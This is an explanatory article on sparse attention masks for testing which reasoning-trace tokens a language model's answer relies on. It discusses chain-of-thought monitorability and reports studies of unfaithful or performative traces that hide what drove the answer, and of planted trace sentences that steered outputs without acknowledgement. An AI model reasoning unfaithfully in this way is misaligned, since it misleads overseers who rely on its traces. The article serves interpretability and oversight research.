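# Sparse Attention Masks for Finding Which Reasoning Tokens a Model's Final Answer Depends On

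## The question, and how a transformer's answer reads its reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace can run to thousands of words, and much of it may play no part in the answer. Sparse attention masks are one way to look for the part that does. A mask limits which pieces of the trace the model can draw on while it produces the answer, and an optimiser tightens that limit until few pieces remain available and the answer still comes out the same. How information moves inside the network determines whether this result shows that the answer depended only on those pieces.

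A model is asked "A shop has 4 boxes of 6 pens and sells 5. How many are left?", writes the trace "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19." and answers "19". The answer could come from the trace, but the arithmetic is easy enough that a capable model might well work out 19 from the question alone, in which case the answer would not depend on the two equations.

People who monitor models need to know which of these they are looking at. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that watching a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. That holds only to the extent that the reasoning is connected to what the model does. An innocuous trace gives little reassurance if the answer can come from elsewhere. Many researchers nevertheless assume the connection. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues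 (2026) classified 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and estimated that 217 of them base a central claim on treating the trace as an account of the model's reasoning. The issue has become more pressing with newer models. The model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's own safety overview calls preserving the ability to monitor traces a core goal of its research.

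### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each number and symbol in the pens trace counts as one token, the trace has twelve tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

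Each layer computes a vector at every position in the sequence and adds it to the vector already there. The sum at a position after a given layer is that position's hidden state, and the running sum across layers is called its residual stream. The hidden state mostly represents the token itself in the early layers and a prediction of the next token in the late ones. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

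Within a layer, one component processes each position on its own. The other component, attention, is the only place where information crosses from one position to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that transformers still use:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per position. The layer multiplies each position's hidden state from the layer below by three learned matrices to get that position's query, key and value. The query works like a search request, the key is like a label to match against the request, and the value is the content the position provides. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions. The score is high when the query of one matches the key of the other.

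Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps those scores moderate. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d, so scores tend to be larger in magnitude when the vectors have more entries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that very large scores early in training push nearly all the weight onto a single position and make the gradients badly scaled.

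Softmax exponentiates each score in a row and divides by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. If a position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three earlier positions, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V averages the three positions' values using these weights. The layer multiplies that average by another learned matrix and adds the result to the position's residual stream. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

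In a language model, a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions, since otherwise the model could look up the token it is learning to predict. The model enforces this by adding a table M to the scores, so the formula becomes softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V. M contains minus infinity wherever a position would attend to a later one and zero everywhere else, and softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. A sparse attention mask puts further negative entries into M, on links from the answer back to the trace.

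Keys and values are computed from hidden states, so **a position attends to the hidden states of earlier positions, not their words**. When the model is about to answer the pens question, layer 20 at that position receives a value computed from the hidden state that the "19" position in the trace held after layer 19. By then, nineteen layers of attention may have added information about "24", "5" and the question itself to that hidden state.

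In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe attention heads as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. They believe that part of a token's stream often holds information from other tokens, and they note that what a layer writes to the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. The hidden state at "19" therefore contains information from other tokens as well as from "19" itself.

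The difference between a trace's words and its hidden states can affect a model's performance. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) wanted answers that depend on the question only through the trace. They blocked the answer tokens from attending to the question but left the trace's hidden states unchanged, so those states were still computed with access to the question. They also tried deleting the question and having the model answer from the trace alone. The trace's words are the same in both set-ups, but blocking attention gave higher accuracy and faithfulness. This fits the idea that the trace's hidden states carry more information about the question than its words do, although deleting the question also shifts the position of every remaining token, which could explain some of the gap.

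### Three senses of "depends on"

The model predicts its answer "19" at the position just before that token, which would typically be a marker that closes the trace. This is the answer position. To ask which trace tokens the answer depends on can then mean any of three things:

- **Which positions does the answer position read directly?** A direct read is information that it takes from a reasoning position by attending to it. The "19" at the end of the trace is the obvious candidate, since copying it is enough.
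- **Which tokens' information reaches the answer by any path through the hidden states?** While the model processes that last "19", its attention can reach back to "24" and "5", and the hidden state at "24" may already contain something of "4" and "6". The answer position can pick all of this up by attending to "19" alone. A path like this is an indirect route, and a token such as "19" that passes on what it has gathered is a relay token.
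- **Which tokens shaped the later text?** The model began its second equation with 24 because the first one ended there. Had it written "4 × 6 = 26", it would probably have continued "26 − 5 = 21". This is the text route. It survives in the words themselves, even if someone wiped every hidden state and had the model process the second equation afresh.

An answer can depend on a token that the answer position doesn't read directly. The answer position may give the first "×" no attention weight, and later hidden states may retain little information about it, but without the multiplication the reasoning would not have produced 24 or 19. Masking the answer position's attention affects only direct reads. It doesn't change the text or remove the information that the visible tokens' hidden states had already picked up from earlier tokens.

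*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes two ways of measuring how much a sentence matters. The first has the model rewrite the trace 100 times from a given sentence onwards, then compares the final answers with those it reaches when the sentence stays in place. The paper describes the result as a total effect, direct plus indirect, and it includes the text route because the later text can change. The second method keeps the text fixed and suppresses attention to the sentence, to try to isolate direct effects.

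The question also provides information. When the model answers, the answer position can normally attend directly to the question's "4", "6" and "5", without using the reasoning trace at all.

### Sufficient and necessary sets

Experiments on a trace usually test one of two properties. A set of tokens is *sufficient* if the answer stays the same when only that set is visible, and *necessary* if removing it changes the answer. A sparse mask that preserves the answer is evidence of sufficiency, which is an easy condition to meet. In the pens trace, the final "19" is probably sufficient by itself. The set "24", "−", "5" is very likely sufficient too, since the model can redo the subtraction from it. Neither set needs to be necessary, because the model can use one in place of the other, or the question in place of both.

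Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define related properties for a whole trace. A trace C is sufficient for an answer A if the entropy H(A | C) is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains once the trace is known. They state that this shows only that the trace contains the information, since the model may still have taken the answer straight from the prompt. A trace is necessary if the answer causally depends on it. Inspecting transcripts can't establish this, so testing it requires changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

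### Do answers rely on the trace?

A model sometimes settles on its answer well before its written reasoning shows it, and this depends a lot on how difficult the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at successive points. At each cut they tried to predict the final answer with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states. They also forced the model to answer immediately, and had another language model judge from the text alone whether an answer had emerged. On MMLU-Redux, a test that relies heavily on recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start of the trace, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Their measure of the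 mismatch, in which zero means that hidden states and text gain information at the same rate, fell from 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux to 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so difficulty does not fully explain the mismatch.

A probe can show that the hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides some evidence of use. A simple probe could decode the final answer before the reasoning trace began, and pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction shifted the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

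Other experiments show that reasoning traces do influence outputs. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a sentence in the trace that told the model to leave out an item it would otherwise almost always name, such as Einstein in a list of great scientists. Without the sentence, the expected item appeared in over 99% of responses. With a blatantly malicious version of it, the figure dropped to 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 8% for two Qwen3 models. The models went on reasoning after the planted sentence, so its influence could have reached the answer entirely by the text route, and the result doesn't show whether the answer positions ever attended to it.

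*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that nearly all the models tested assigned a higher probability to their eventual answer as they were given more of the trace, which suggests that the answer was not fixed at the outset.

Both patterns can occur within a single trace. Across nine open-weight models, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that the most common mismatch is a trace that continues after the model has settled on its answer. It recommends that monitors distinguish the reasoning the answer depends on from the text that follows. Sparse masks are meant to make this distinction for each token.

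### Reliance is not faithfulness

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Even a perfect list of the tokens the answer relied on would not establish this. Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful trace: its steps must be causally relevant to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on those steps, the trace must disclose every critical cause, and it should meet the standards of sound reasoning. They treat the last requirement as less strict because a model may reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

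An answer can rely fully on a trace that is not faithful. Suppose the pens question includes the remark "a teacher got 21". The model writes "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 21." and answers "21" by copying the end of its trace. Hiding the trace might change the answer, so the reliance is real. But the trace presents 21 as the result of a subtraction, when it came from the teacher. Barez and colleagues use a similar example, in which a wrong sum inserted into the prompt reappears as a step in the working. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also separates research on whether the answer depends on the trace from research on whether the trace discloses what in the prompt influenced the answer.

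A trace can also be useful to a model without being a correct derivation. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems, each paired with the trace of a different problem. The models learned to write traces about quantities unrelated to the question, but they still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, including nearly all those with up to four operations. Accuracy fell sharply on longer problems, to 20% at fifteen operations, where always answering zero would score about 15%. Puduppully and colleagues point out that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

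Reliance is still worth measuring because faithfulness requires it. A trace cannot be an account of where the answer came from if the answer does not depend on it. In *AtManRL*, Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) train masks of the kind described here. They use "saliency" to mean the measurable causal contribution of reasoning tokens to the answer, and they call it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Greater reliance also does not reliably mean greater faithfulness. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Yet Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less when the researchers cut the answer's attention to the trace.

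## Applying a mask: which attention links are cut, and how

A sparse mask can block one of the answer position's attention links by adding minus infinity to the link's score before softmax, or weaken the link by adding a finite negative number instead.

### What a mask does to the weights

Suppose that in one head of one layer an answer position gives three trace tokens the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding a number mⱼ to token j's score multiplies its exponentiated score by e^mⱼ, and softmax then divides by the new total. The new weight is

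wⱼ′ = wⱼ·e^mⱼ / Σₖ wₖ·e^mₖ

If three tokens have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first sets its weight to zero. Dividing the other two by their sum, 0.4, gives 0.75 and 0.25. Adding −4 to the first token's score instead multiplies its 0.6 by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. Dividing all three by their new sum then gives roughly 0.03, 0.73 and 0.24.

For blocking, the formula reduces to the old weight divided by one minus the total weight blocked. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) derives this for models that describe images, and shows that the remaining links together gain exactly as much weight as the blocked ones lose, so a mask also strengthens the links it leaves. In the example, each remaining token gets two and a half times its previous weight. If the blocked tokens had held 95% of the weight, each remaining token would get twenty times its previous weight. A sparse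 mask on a long trace may well block that much.

If the answer stays the same, the kept tokens are enough when the model reads them at these higher strengths. If it changes, the cause may be missing information or weak links that became strong. Bogdan and colleagues, who cut attention to whole sentences, state that their method assumes the cut doesn't make the model behave abnormally. Partly for this reason, they compared the results with those from their rewriting method.

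*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares masks that delete the hidden tokens' share of attention with masks that also rescale the remaining weights. Let r be the fraction of attention weight on the kept tokens, μ_S the weighted average of their values, and μ_T the same average for the hidden tokens. The unmasked head outputs rμ_S + (1 − r)μ_T. Deletion leaves rμ_S, which is off by (1 − r)μ_T. Rescaling gives μ_S, which is off by (1 − r)(μ_S − μ_T). When the two averages are close, a mask with rescaling can remove most of the attention weight and barely change the head's output. In the paper's experiments, rescaling could substantially reduce the number of tokens needed to preserve the model's performance, though the reduction depended on the model and on how much loss the test allowed. A small kept set may therefore reproduce the right average without containing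 the tokens that held the useful information.

The effect of suppression depends on the other scores in the row, because softmax responds only to differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, as *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) notes in a proof. Lowering every trace token's score by 4 would therefore shift weight towards the question but leave the trace tokens in the same proportions to each other. A fixed penalty also has less effect on a token that dominates its row. A penalty of 4 cuts a weight of 0.6 to 0.03 but a weight of 0.999 only to about 0.95. Suppression can therefore support the claim that the answer tolerates less attention to a token, but only blocking can support the stronger claim that the token was unavailable to the answer position. However, a suppression penalty can vary smoothly, so an optimiser can fit a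 mask by gradient descent.

The rescaling comes from softmax, which makes the weights in each row sum to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes newer forms of attention that drop this requirement and compute each token's weight independently. In such a model, blocking one token would leave the other weights in that row unchanged.

### Attention knockout, AtMan and a toy model

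The use of masks to trace information in language models goes back to Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), who studied how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 sentences that GPT-2 (48 layers) completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J (28 layers). Their method, attention knockout, blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They moved the window through the network and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

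Blocking the subject tokens, "Beats Music", lowered the probability by up to 60% when the window covered the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation "is owned by", lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position receives information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

They also tried leaving only one subject token visible in GPT-2. The prediction usually survived if this was the subject's last token. When they blocked that token and left another visible, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. The last token is the only subject token that can attend to the whole subject. Keeping it alone worked because its hidden state had already collected information from the tokens before it.

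*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) weakens attention links instead of removing them. Masking tokens out entirely did not give satisfactory results. The method suppresses one token at a time, in all layers and heads and for every position that attends to it, then measures the change in cross-entropy loss on the target text. A higher loss means the model gives that text a lower probability. With the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target "fries", the loss was 1.72 before any token was suppressed. Suppressing "burgers" gave the highest score of any token, 14.2. On a reading-comprehension test, AtMan located the relevant words with a mean average precision of 73.7, against 72.7 for the best gradient-based method.

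AtMan suppresses a token by multiplying its attention scores by 1 − f, with f set to 0.9. This moves every score towards zero. A score of 2 falls to 0.2, but a score of −2 rises to −0.2, so the token meant to be suppressed receives more weight. Adding a negative number avoids this because it always lowers the score.

The method needs one pass through the model per token. That was manageable for passages averaging 153 tokens, but a reasoning trace can have thousands. Suppressing single tokens also often fails when the input is redundant, because the model can use another copy of the information. For images, Deiseroth and colleagues dealt with this by suppressing groups of tokens with similar initial vectors. Fitting a single mask over the whole trace replaces the token-by-token loop with a search over combinations.

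Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, applied knockout to multi-step reasoning in a very small model with six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. The model's input was a shuffled list of the edges of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and it had to output the path from the root to the goal. It was correct on 99.7% of unseen trees.

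The model worked backwards from the goal. Its first layer copied each edge's starting node into the hidden state at the edge's end node. Each later layer could then move one step up from the goal, up to a total of five steps. For longer paths, the model also worked backwards from other nodes at the same time and stored the partial paths at positions whose tokens carried no useful information, such as commas. The researchers called these register tokens. A probe trained on the hidden states there recovered the stored paths with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8%. Swapping in hidden states from a different tree had no effect on paths of up to four steps, little effect on paths of five steps, and a significant effect on longer paths.

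Brinkmann and colleagues tested which register tokens mattered for a given prediction by blocking the final position from attending to them in both of the last two layers. If they had blocked only one layer, the same information could have passed through the other. The last two layers were a reasonable choice in this model because the step-by-step backward search explained most of what the first four did, but the layers of a large model don't divide so cleanly.

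### Which positions lose access

These early studies differ in which tokens' attention they restrict. Geva and colleagues changed one row of the attention table, while AtMan weakens attention to a token in all later rows. In a reasoning model, the narrower mask changes only the rows for the answer positions. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses such a mask on models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. It stops the answer token from attending to selected positions at every layer and head, and in a further test leaves one reasoning position open at a time. If an answer has several tokens, the mask must cover all their rows. Otherwise, a later answer token can attend to an earlier one whose attention to the trace was unrestricted.

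An answer-row mask supports claims about direct reads only. The distance between this and a claim about dependence can be very large, as an experiment in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, predicted its answer at a colon, and the researchers blocked attention to an earlier token that bore on the answer:

| Positions blocked from the earlier token | Correct answers kept |
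|---|---|
| Only the colon | 99.7% |
| Only the tokens in between | 90.6% |
| All later tokens | 25.3% |

The model lost nearly three-quarters of its correct answers when neither the colon nor the tokens in between could attend to the earlier token. Blocking only one of these routes had little effect because the other was usually enough, so an answer-row mask would wrongly class the earlier token as dispensable.

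The wider mask, which hides a token from all later positions, can therefore support a claim about every path through the hidden states. If the trace's words stay fixed, though, information from that token can still reach the answer through the later text. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) hid one span at a time from everything after it, in worked additions by versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3. He measured how far the model's predictions for the answer tokens moved using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. For the final version of the model, the average shift was at most 0.107 for spans in the first four-fifths of the trace and was 0.489 for spans in the last fifth.

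Dalton warns against concluding that the early spans were unused. Hiding a span moved predictions in the next span by 1.424 on average, but by only 0.022 in spans eleven or more places later. This fits a chain in which each step mainly affects the next. Because the words are fixed, the next step remains in the text even when the model would no longer have written it, so the effect isn't passed on to later steps.

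The timing of the mask also matters. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes blocking attention while the model reads its context from blocking it while the model generates actions. In a reasoning model, blocking attention only from the start of the answer amounts to an answer-row mask.

### Layers, heads and units

A preserved answer is evidence that the kept tokens are sufficient only if the mask applies in every layer. If the mask covers only a window of layers, the answer position can still read the masked tokens in the other layers. Masking a window instead tests where in the network reading those tokens matters. *VLA-Trace* likewise blocks a pathway in all layers to test whether it is needed at all.

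The result of a window test depends on the window's width. When Geva and colleagues varied the window from 1 to 21 layers, blocking the relation tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 made no significant difference, and wider windows generally produced larger drops. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used a seven-layer window because information travels across several layers. They tested questions that combine two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Their models had between 32 and 80 layers, so the window covered about 22% of the shallowest model's layers and 9% of the deepest's, which makes its effects hard to compare across models.

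Any cut also disturbs the computation to some degree. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore adds controls that block other kinds of links in the same layers. If a control does as much damage as blocking the link under test, the damage is poor evidence that this link carried the information.

Most of these masks hide a blocked token from every head. Masking each head separately can show which heads use the token. Wahba and colleagues ranked heads by how much blocking their attention to an image should affect a given word. For the word "sheep" in one caption, their method selected 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. Across six models and two sets of photographs, blocking the selected heads lowered the log-probability of words for objects by 0.21 to 1.75, while blocking random sets of the same size changed it by at most 0.04. Blocking the heads that attended most to the image produced on average at most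 37% of the effect, so how strongly a head attends to the image is a poor guide to its influence on the word.

Per-head masks make it harder to say which tokens the answer depends on, because a token hidden from 1,023 heads is still available to the answer if one head can attend to it. They also require many more settings. With 1,024 heads and a trace of 1,000 tokens, each answer position has about a million links to set, compared with 1,000 when all heads share a mask.

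The last choice is how many tokens to mask as a unit. Masking single tokens gives the most detailed result, but the model can often recover a missing token from its neighbours. Masking larger units removes more of this redundant information at once, but doesn't show which words within them mattered. Deiseroth and colleagues also tested AtMan on whole chunks of text, which greatly reduced the number of passes and gave explanations they considered more natural to read.

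Dalton's addition experiments show that the amount of text hidden at once can matter. A carry usually appears in two neighbouring spans, one that produces it and one that uses it. Dalton hid parts of the earlier text and let the model continue writing. Hiding only the span that used the carry was not substantially more disruptive than hiding a random span, so testing spans one by one would have made the carry look unimportant. Hiding both spans reduced the final model's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% for a random pair. But hiding both also disrupted other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the loss cannot be attributed to the carry alone.

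### Tokens that stay visible

Masks usually leave the first token of the sequence visible, even when its content has nothing to do with the answer. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one across the visible tokens, even when none of them is useful. In that case, many heads put the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If a sink has a weight of 0.9 and two trace tokens have 0.06 and 0.04, blocking the sink raises those two to 0.6 and 0.4, so the head's whole output then comes from tokens that had little weight before.

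Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position typically reduced the probability of the answer substantially, whatever token was there. Blocking it had also inflated some of their main results. The drop of up to 60% from blocking the subject shrank to at most 40% when the first position stayed visible. In GPT-J, blocking the other tokens in layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by about 20% when the first position was also blocked and by less than 5% when it wasn't. A mask that hides the first token could therefore make other tokens look more important than they are.

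The answer position must have at least one token to attend to, since softmax would otherwise divide zero by zero. In practice it can always attend to itself. Formatting tokens, such as the markers that separate the question from the reply, may also be worth leaving visible. They indicate that an answer should come next, and without them the model might produce a different kind of text. It would then seem that the mask had hidden information needed for the answer, even if the model still had all of it.

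Leaving every formatting token visible is also risky. Spans of pure formatting had little influence in Dalton's additions, but the toy model of Brinkmann and colleagues stored partial solutions at its commas. If a mask hides every number in a trace but exempts punctuation, the answer position could still read intermediate results from the punctuation. One safeguard is to count the exempt tokens as kept, and to check whether the answer stays the same when the mask hides the punctuation too.

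## Optimising the mask by gradient descent

A researcher who sets a mask by hand tests one guess about which tokens the answer needs. Trying every guess is feasible only for very short traces. Ten tokens allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kept sets (the reasoning tokens that the answer positions may still attend to), and 1,000 tokens allow about 10³⁰¹. Gradient descent searches these possibilities without trying each one. Each token gets an adjustable number that controls how visible it is. The optimiser calculates how a small change in each number would affect the model's output, adjusts all the numbers at once, and repeats.

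### The price of a token

The model's own weights stay frozen during the search, since the aim is to learn about the model as it is. Let zⱼ be 1 if the mask keeps trace token j and 0 if it hides it. The problem is to find the values of z that minimise

D(z) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

D is the preservation loss, which measures how much the masked model's answer differs from the unmasked model's. The sum counts the kept tokens. λ is the penalty for each kept token, in units of loss.

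The result can depend heavily on λ, as the pens question shows. Its trace, "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19.", has ten tokens if the full stops are left aside. Suppose the model gives the answer "19" a probability p of 0.98 when all ten are visible, 0.95 when only the trace's final "19" is visible, and 0.60 when only "24" and "5" are. These figures are invented. With −ln p as the preservation loss, the totals are:

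| Kept set | p | −ln p | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tokens | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| "19" | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| "24" and "5" | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.531 | 0.513 |

At λ = 0.01 the best of these sets is "19" alone, and at λ = 0.001 it is the whole trace. The best set changes at about λ = 0.0035, where the penalty for the nine extra tokens equals the reduction in loss they provide. Keeping "24" and "5" is worse than keeping "19" at every λ, because it uses more tokens and preserves the answer less well. The objective therefore favours a copy of the result over the numbers that produced it.

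If λ is high enough, the best mask hides everything. Suppose the model gives "19" a probability of 0.30 from the question alone. The empty set then has a loss of 1.20, which is lower than the loss from keeping only "19" once λ exceeds about 1.15. If the model could reach 0.95 from the question alone, the empty set would have the lower loss at any positive λ. An empty kept set at a low λ is a useful finding because it suggests that the answer positions did not need to read the trace.

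A single value of λ gives one point on a trade-off between size and loss, so it makes sense to fit masks at many values and report them all, though even this can miss good sets. Suppose a set of five tokens gives p = 0.96 and no smaller set reaches that value. It beats "19" only when λ is below 0.0026 and beats the full trace only when λ is above 0.0041, so no value of λ selects it. One alternative is to set a limit on the loss in advance and look for the smallest set within that limit. A limit of 0.045 would select the five-token set.

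Fixing the loss also avoids a problem with long traces. At λ = 0.001, the penalty for keeping every token is 0.01 in the pens trace but 10 in a trace of 10,000 tokens. A total loss of 10 on the answer corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005, so the optimiser can reach a lower objective by removing tokens the answer depends on than by keeping the whole trace. Anyone who tunes λ on short traces and applies it to long ones will therefore get masks that remove a much larger share of the tokens, and could mistake this for evidence that long traces contain more unused text.

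### Which output to preserve

The loss −ln p is the cross-entropy on the model's own answer. It considers only the probability of the tokens that the model actually answered with. The other common choice compares the full output distributions, using the KL divergence

Σ P ln(P/Q)

where P is the probability of each possible token without the mask, Q is its probability with the mask, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

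The two losses can favour different masks when the model is unsure. Suppose the unmasked model gives "19" a probability of 0.6 and "21" a probability of 0.4, perhaps because the trace mentions that a teacher got 21. One mask leaves these probabilities unchanged, while another hides the remark about the teacher and raises the probability of "19" to 0.99.

| Mask | Probability of "19" | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
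|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the remark visible | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Hides the remark | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.18 |

Cross-entropy is lower for the second mask, even though that mask changes the model's prediction a great deal. Cross-entropy is the right loss for finding which tokens support the answer, but it doesn't reward keeping tokens that lowered the model's confidence in that answer. KL divergence does, so it is better for finding what the model's whole prediction depends on.

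When the model is nearly certain, the two losses usually agree on the direction of a change, but their scales differ. In the earlier example, if all the remaining probability went to a single wrong answer, the switch from "19" to the full trace would happen at a λ of about 0.0013 under KL divergence instead of 0.0035. A λ chosen for one loss therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, also uses KL divergence as a score. It offers nine test problems for methods that analyse reasoning traces, and one is to choose which sentences to keep in a summary of the trace. A summary's score is the average of two KL divergences, one for the answer and one for tokens. This task selects text, whereas an attention mask leaves the text in place and restricts which tokens can attend to it.

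In a longer answer such as "The shop has 19 pens left", most tokens are easy to predict without the trace, so averaging either loss over all of them dilutes the effect of the one token that matters. If the probability of "19" falls to 0.60, that token contributes 0.51 to the loss by itself, but only 0.07 when the loss is averaged over seven tokens. An answer may also repeat its result, and the model can copy the second mention from the first, so the loss there depends little on the trace. Scoring only the first occurrence of the result avoids both problems.

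### Making a yes/no choice differentiable

Gradient descent relies on small changes to each number it optimises, so it can't directly optimise a zⱼ that must be either 0 or 1. The usual solution is to replace each zⱼ with a gate that can take values in between, then push the gates towards 0 or 1. Inside attention, a gate multiplies the token's exponentiated score, which is the same as adding ln zⱼ to the score. A gate of 1 adds nothing, 0.5 adds −0.69, and 0 adds minus infinity, which blocks the link.

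The simplest gate is the sigmoid, z = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which turns any real number θ into a value between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts θ, and the sum of the gates stands in for the number of kept tokens. Since a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, every token stays at least slightly visible.

A token that dominates its row can keep most of its attention weight even when its gate is nearly closed. For example, a gate of 0.05 lowers a weight of 0.999 only to 0.98. The penalty then counts only a twentieth of a token, while the head still reads almost all of it. An optimiser will exploit this if it can. Rounding the gates to 0 and 1 after fitting and measuring the loss again tests for this. If the answer changes, the fitted mask relied on partial visibility, and its low penalty is not evidence of a small sufficient set.

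Hard-concrete gates, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018 for removing weights from neural networks, can reach 0 and 1 exactly. Each gate is random during fitting:

1. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + θ)/β), where β controls how strongly s clusters near 0 and 1.
3. Stretch s from the range 0 to 1 to a slightly wider one, typically −0.1 to 1.1.
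4. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

With θ = 0 and the common choice β = 2/3, the gate is fully closed about 17% of the time, fully open about 17% of the time, and in between otherwise. As θ rises, the gate is open more often. The probability that a gate is not fully closed is sigmoid(θ + 1.6) for these settings, so the loss can include a direct penalty on the expected number of kept tokens. This penalty counts a gate of 0.05 as a whole token, so partly visible tokens are no longer penalised less than fully visible ones. The drawback is that the loss varies from one draw to the next, so a fit needs more steps or several draws per step to average out the noise.

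A straight-through estimator instead rounds each gate to 0 or 1 when the model runs, so the loss is always that of a real yes/no mask. It calculates the gradient as if the gates had not been rounded, using the slope of the sigmoid. If θ = 0.4, the sigmoid gives 0.60, the model runs with a gate of 1, and the gradient uses a slope of 0.24. Because this is not the gradient of the function the model computed, it can point the wrong way, especially when several tokens matter only in combination.

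### Where the search begins

All of these methods adjust the mask according to local slopes, so the starting point can affect which tokens survive. Suppose the optimiser works directly with mⱼ, the number added to token j's score. For one attention head, let wⱼ′ be the token's current weight, vⱼ its value vector, and o the head's current output. A small increase in mⱼ changes the output at the rate

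wⱼ′(vⱼ − o)

A token therefore has little effect on the gradient if its weight is close to zero or its value is close to what the head already outputs. A completely blocked token is hard to recover because its weight is zero. For a token with an unmasked weight of 0.6, the slope is nearly 400 times smaller with a penalty of 10 than with a penalty of 4, and an infinite penalty makes it zero. A search that begins with hidden tokens should suppress them only moderately, so that the gradient still indicates which ones would help.

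Repetition also causes problems. In an extreme case from Ivanova and colleagues, a Qwen model solves a counting problem, gets 16, and then checks itself 13 times without changing the answer. If a search starts with everything visible, hiding any single "16" should barely change the loss, so each copy's gradient is close to zero. The penalty can then close many of the gates together until the loss rises, and a small difference between copies may determine which one stays visible. If the search starts with every copy suppressed, opening any of them lowers the loss, so several may open at once. Repeating the fit from different starting points shows whether a particular token is needed or was kept by chance.

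### Differentiable masking

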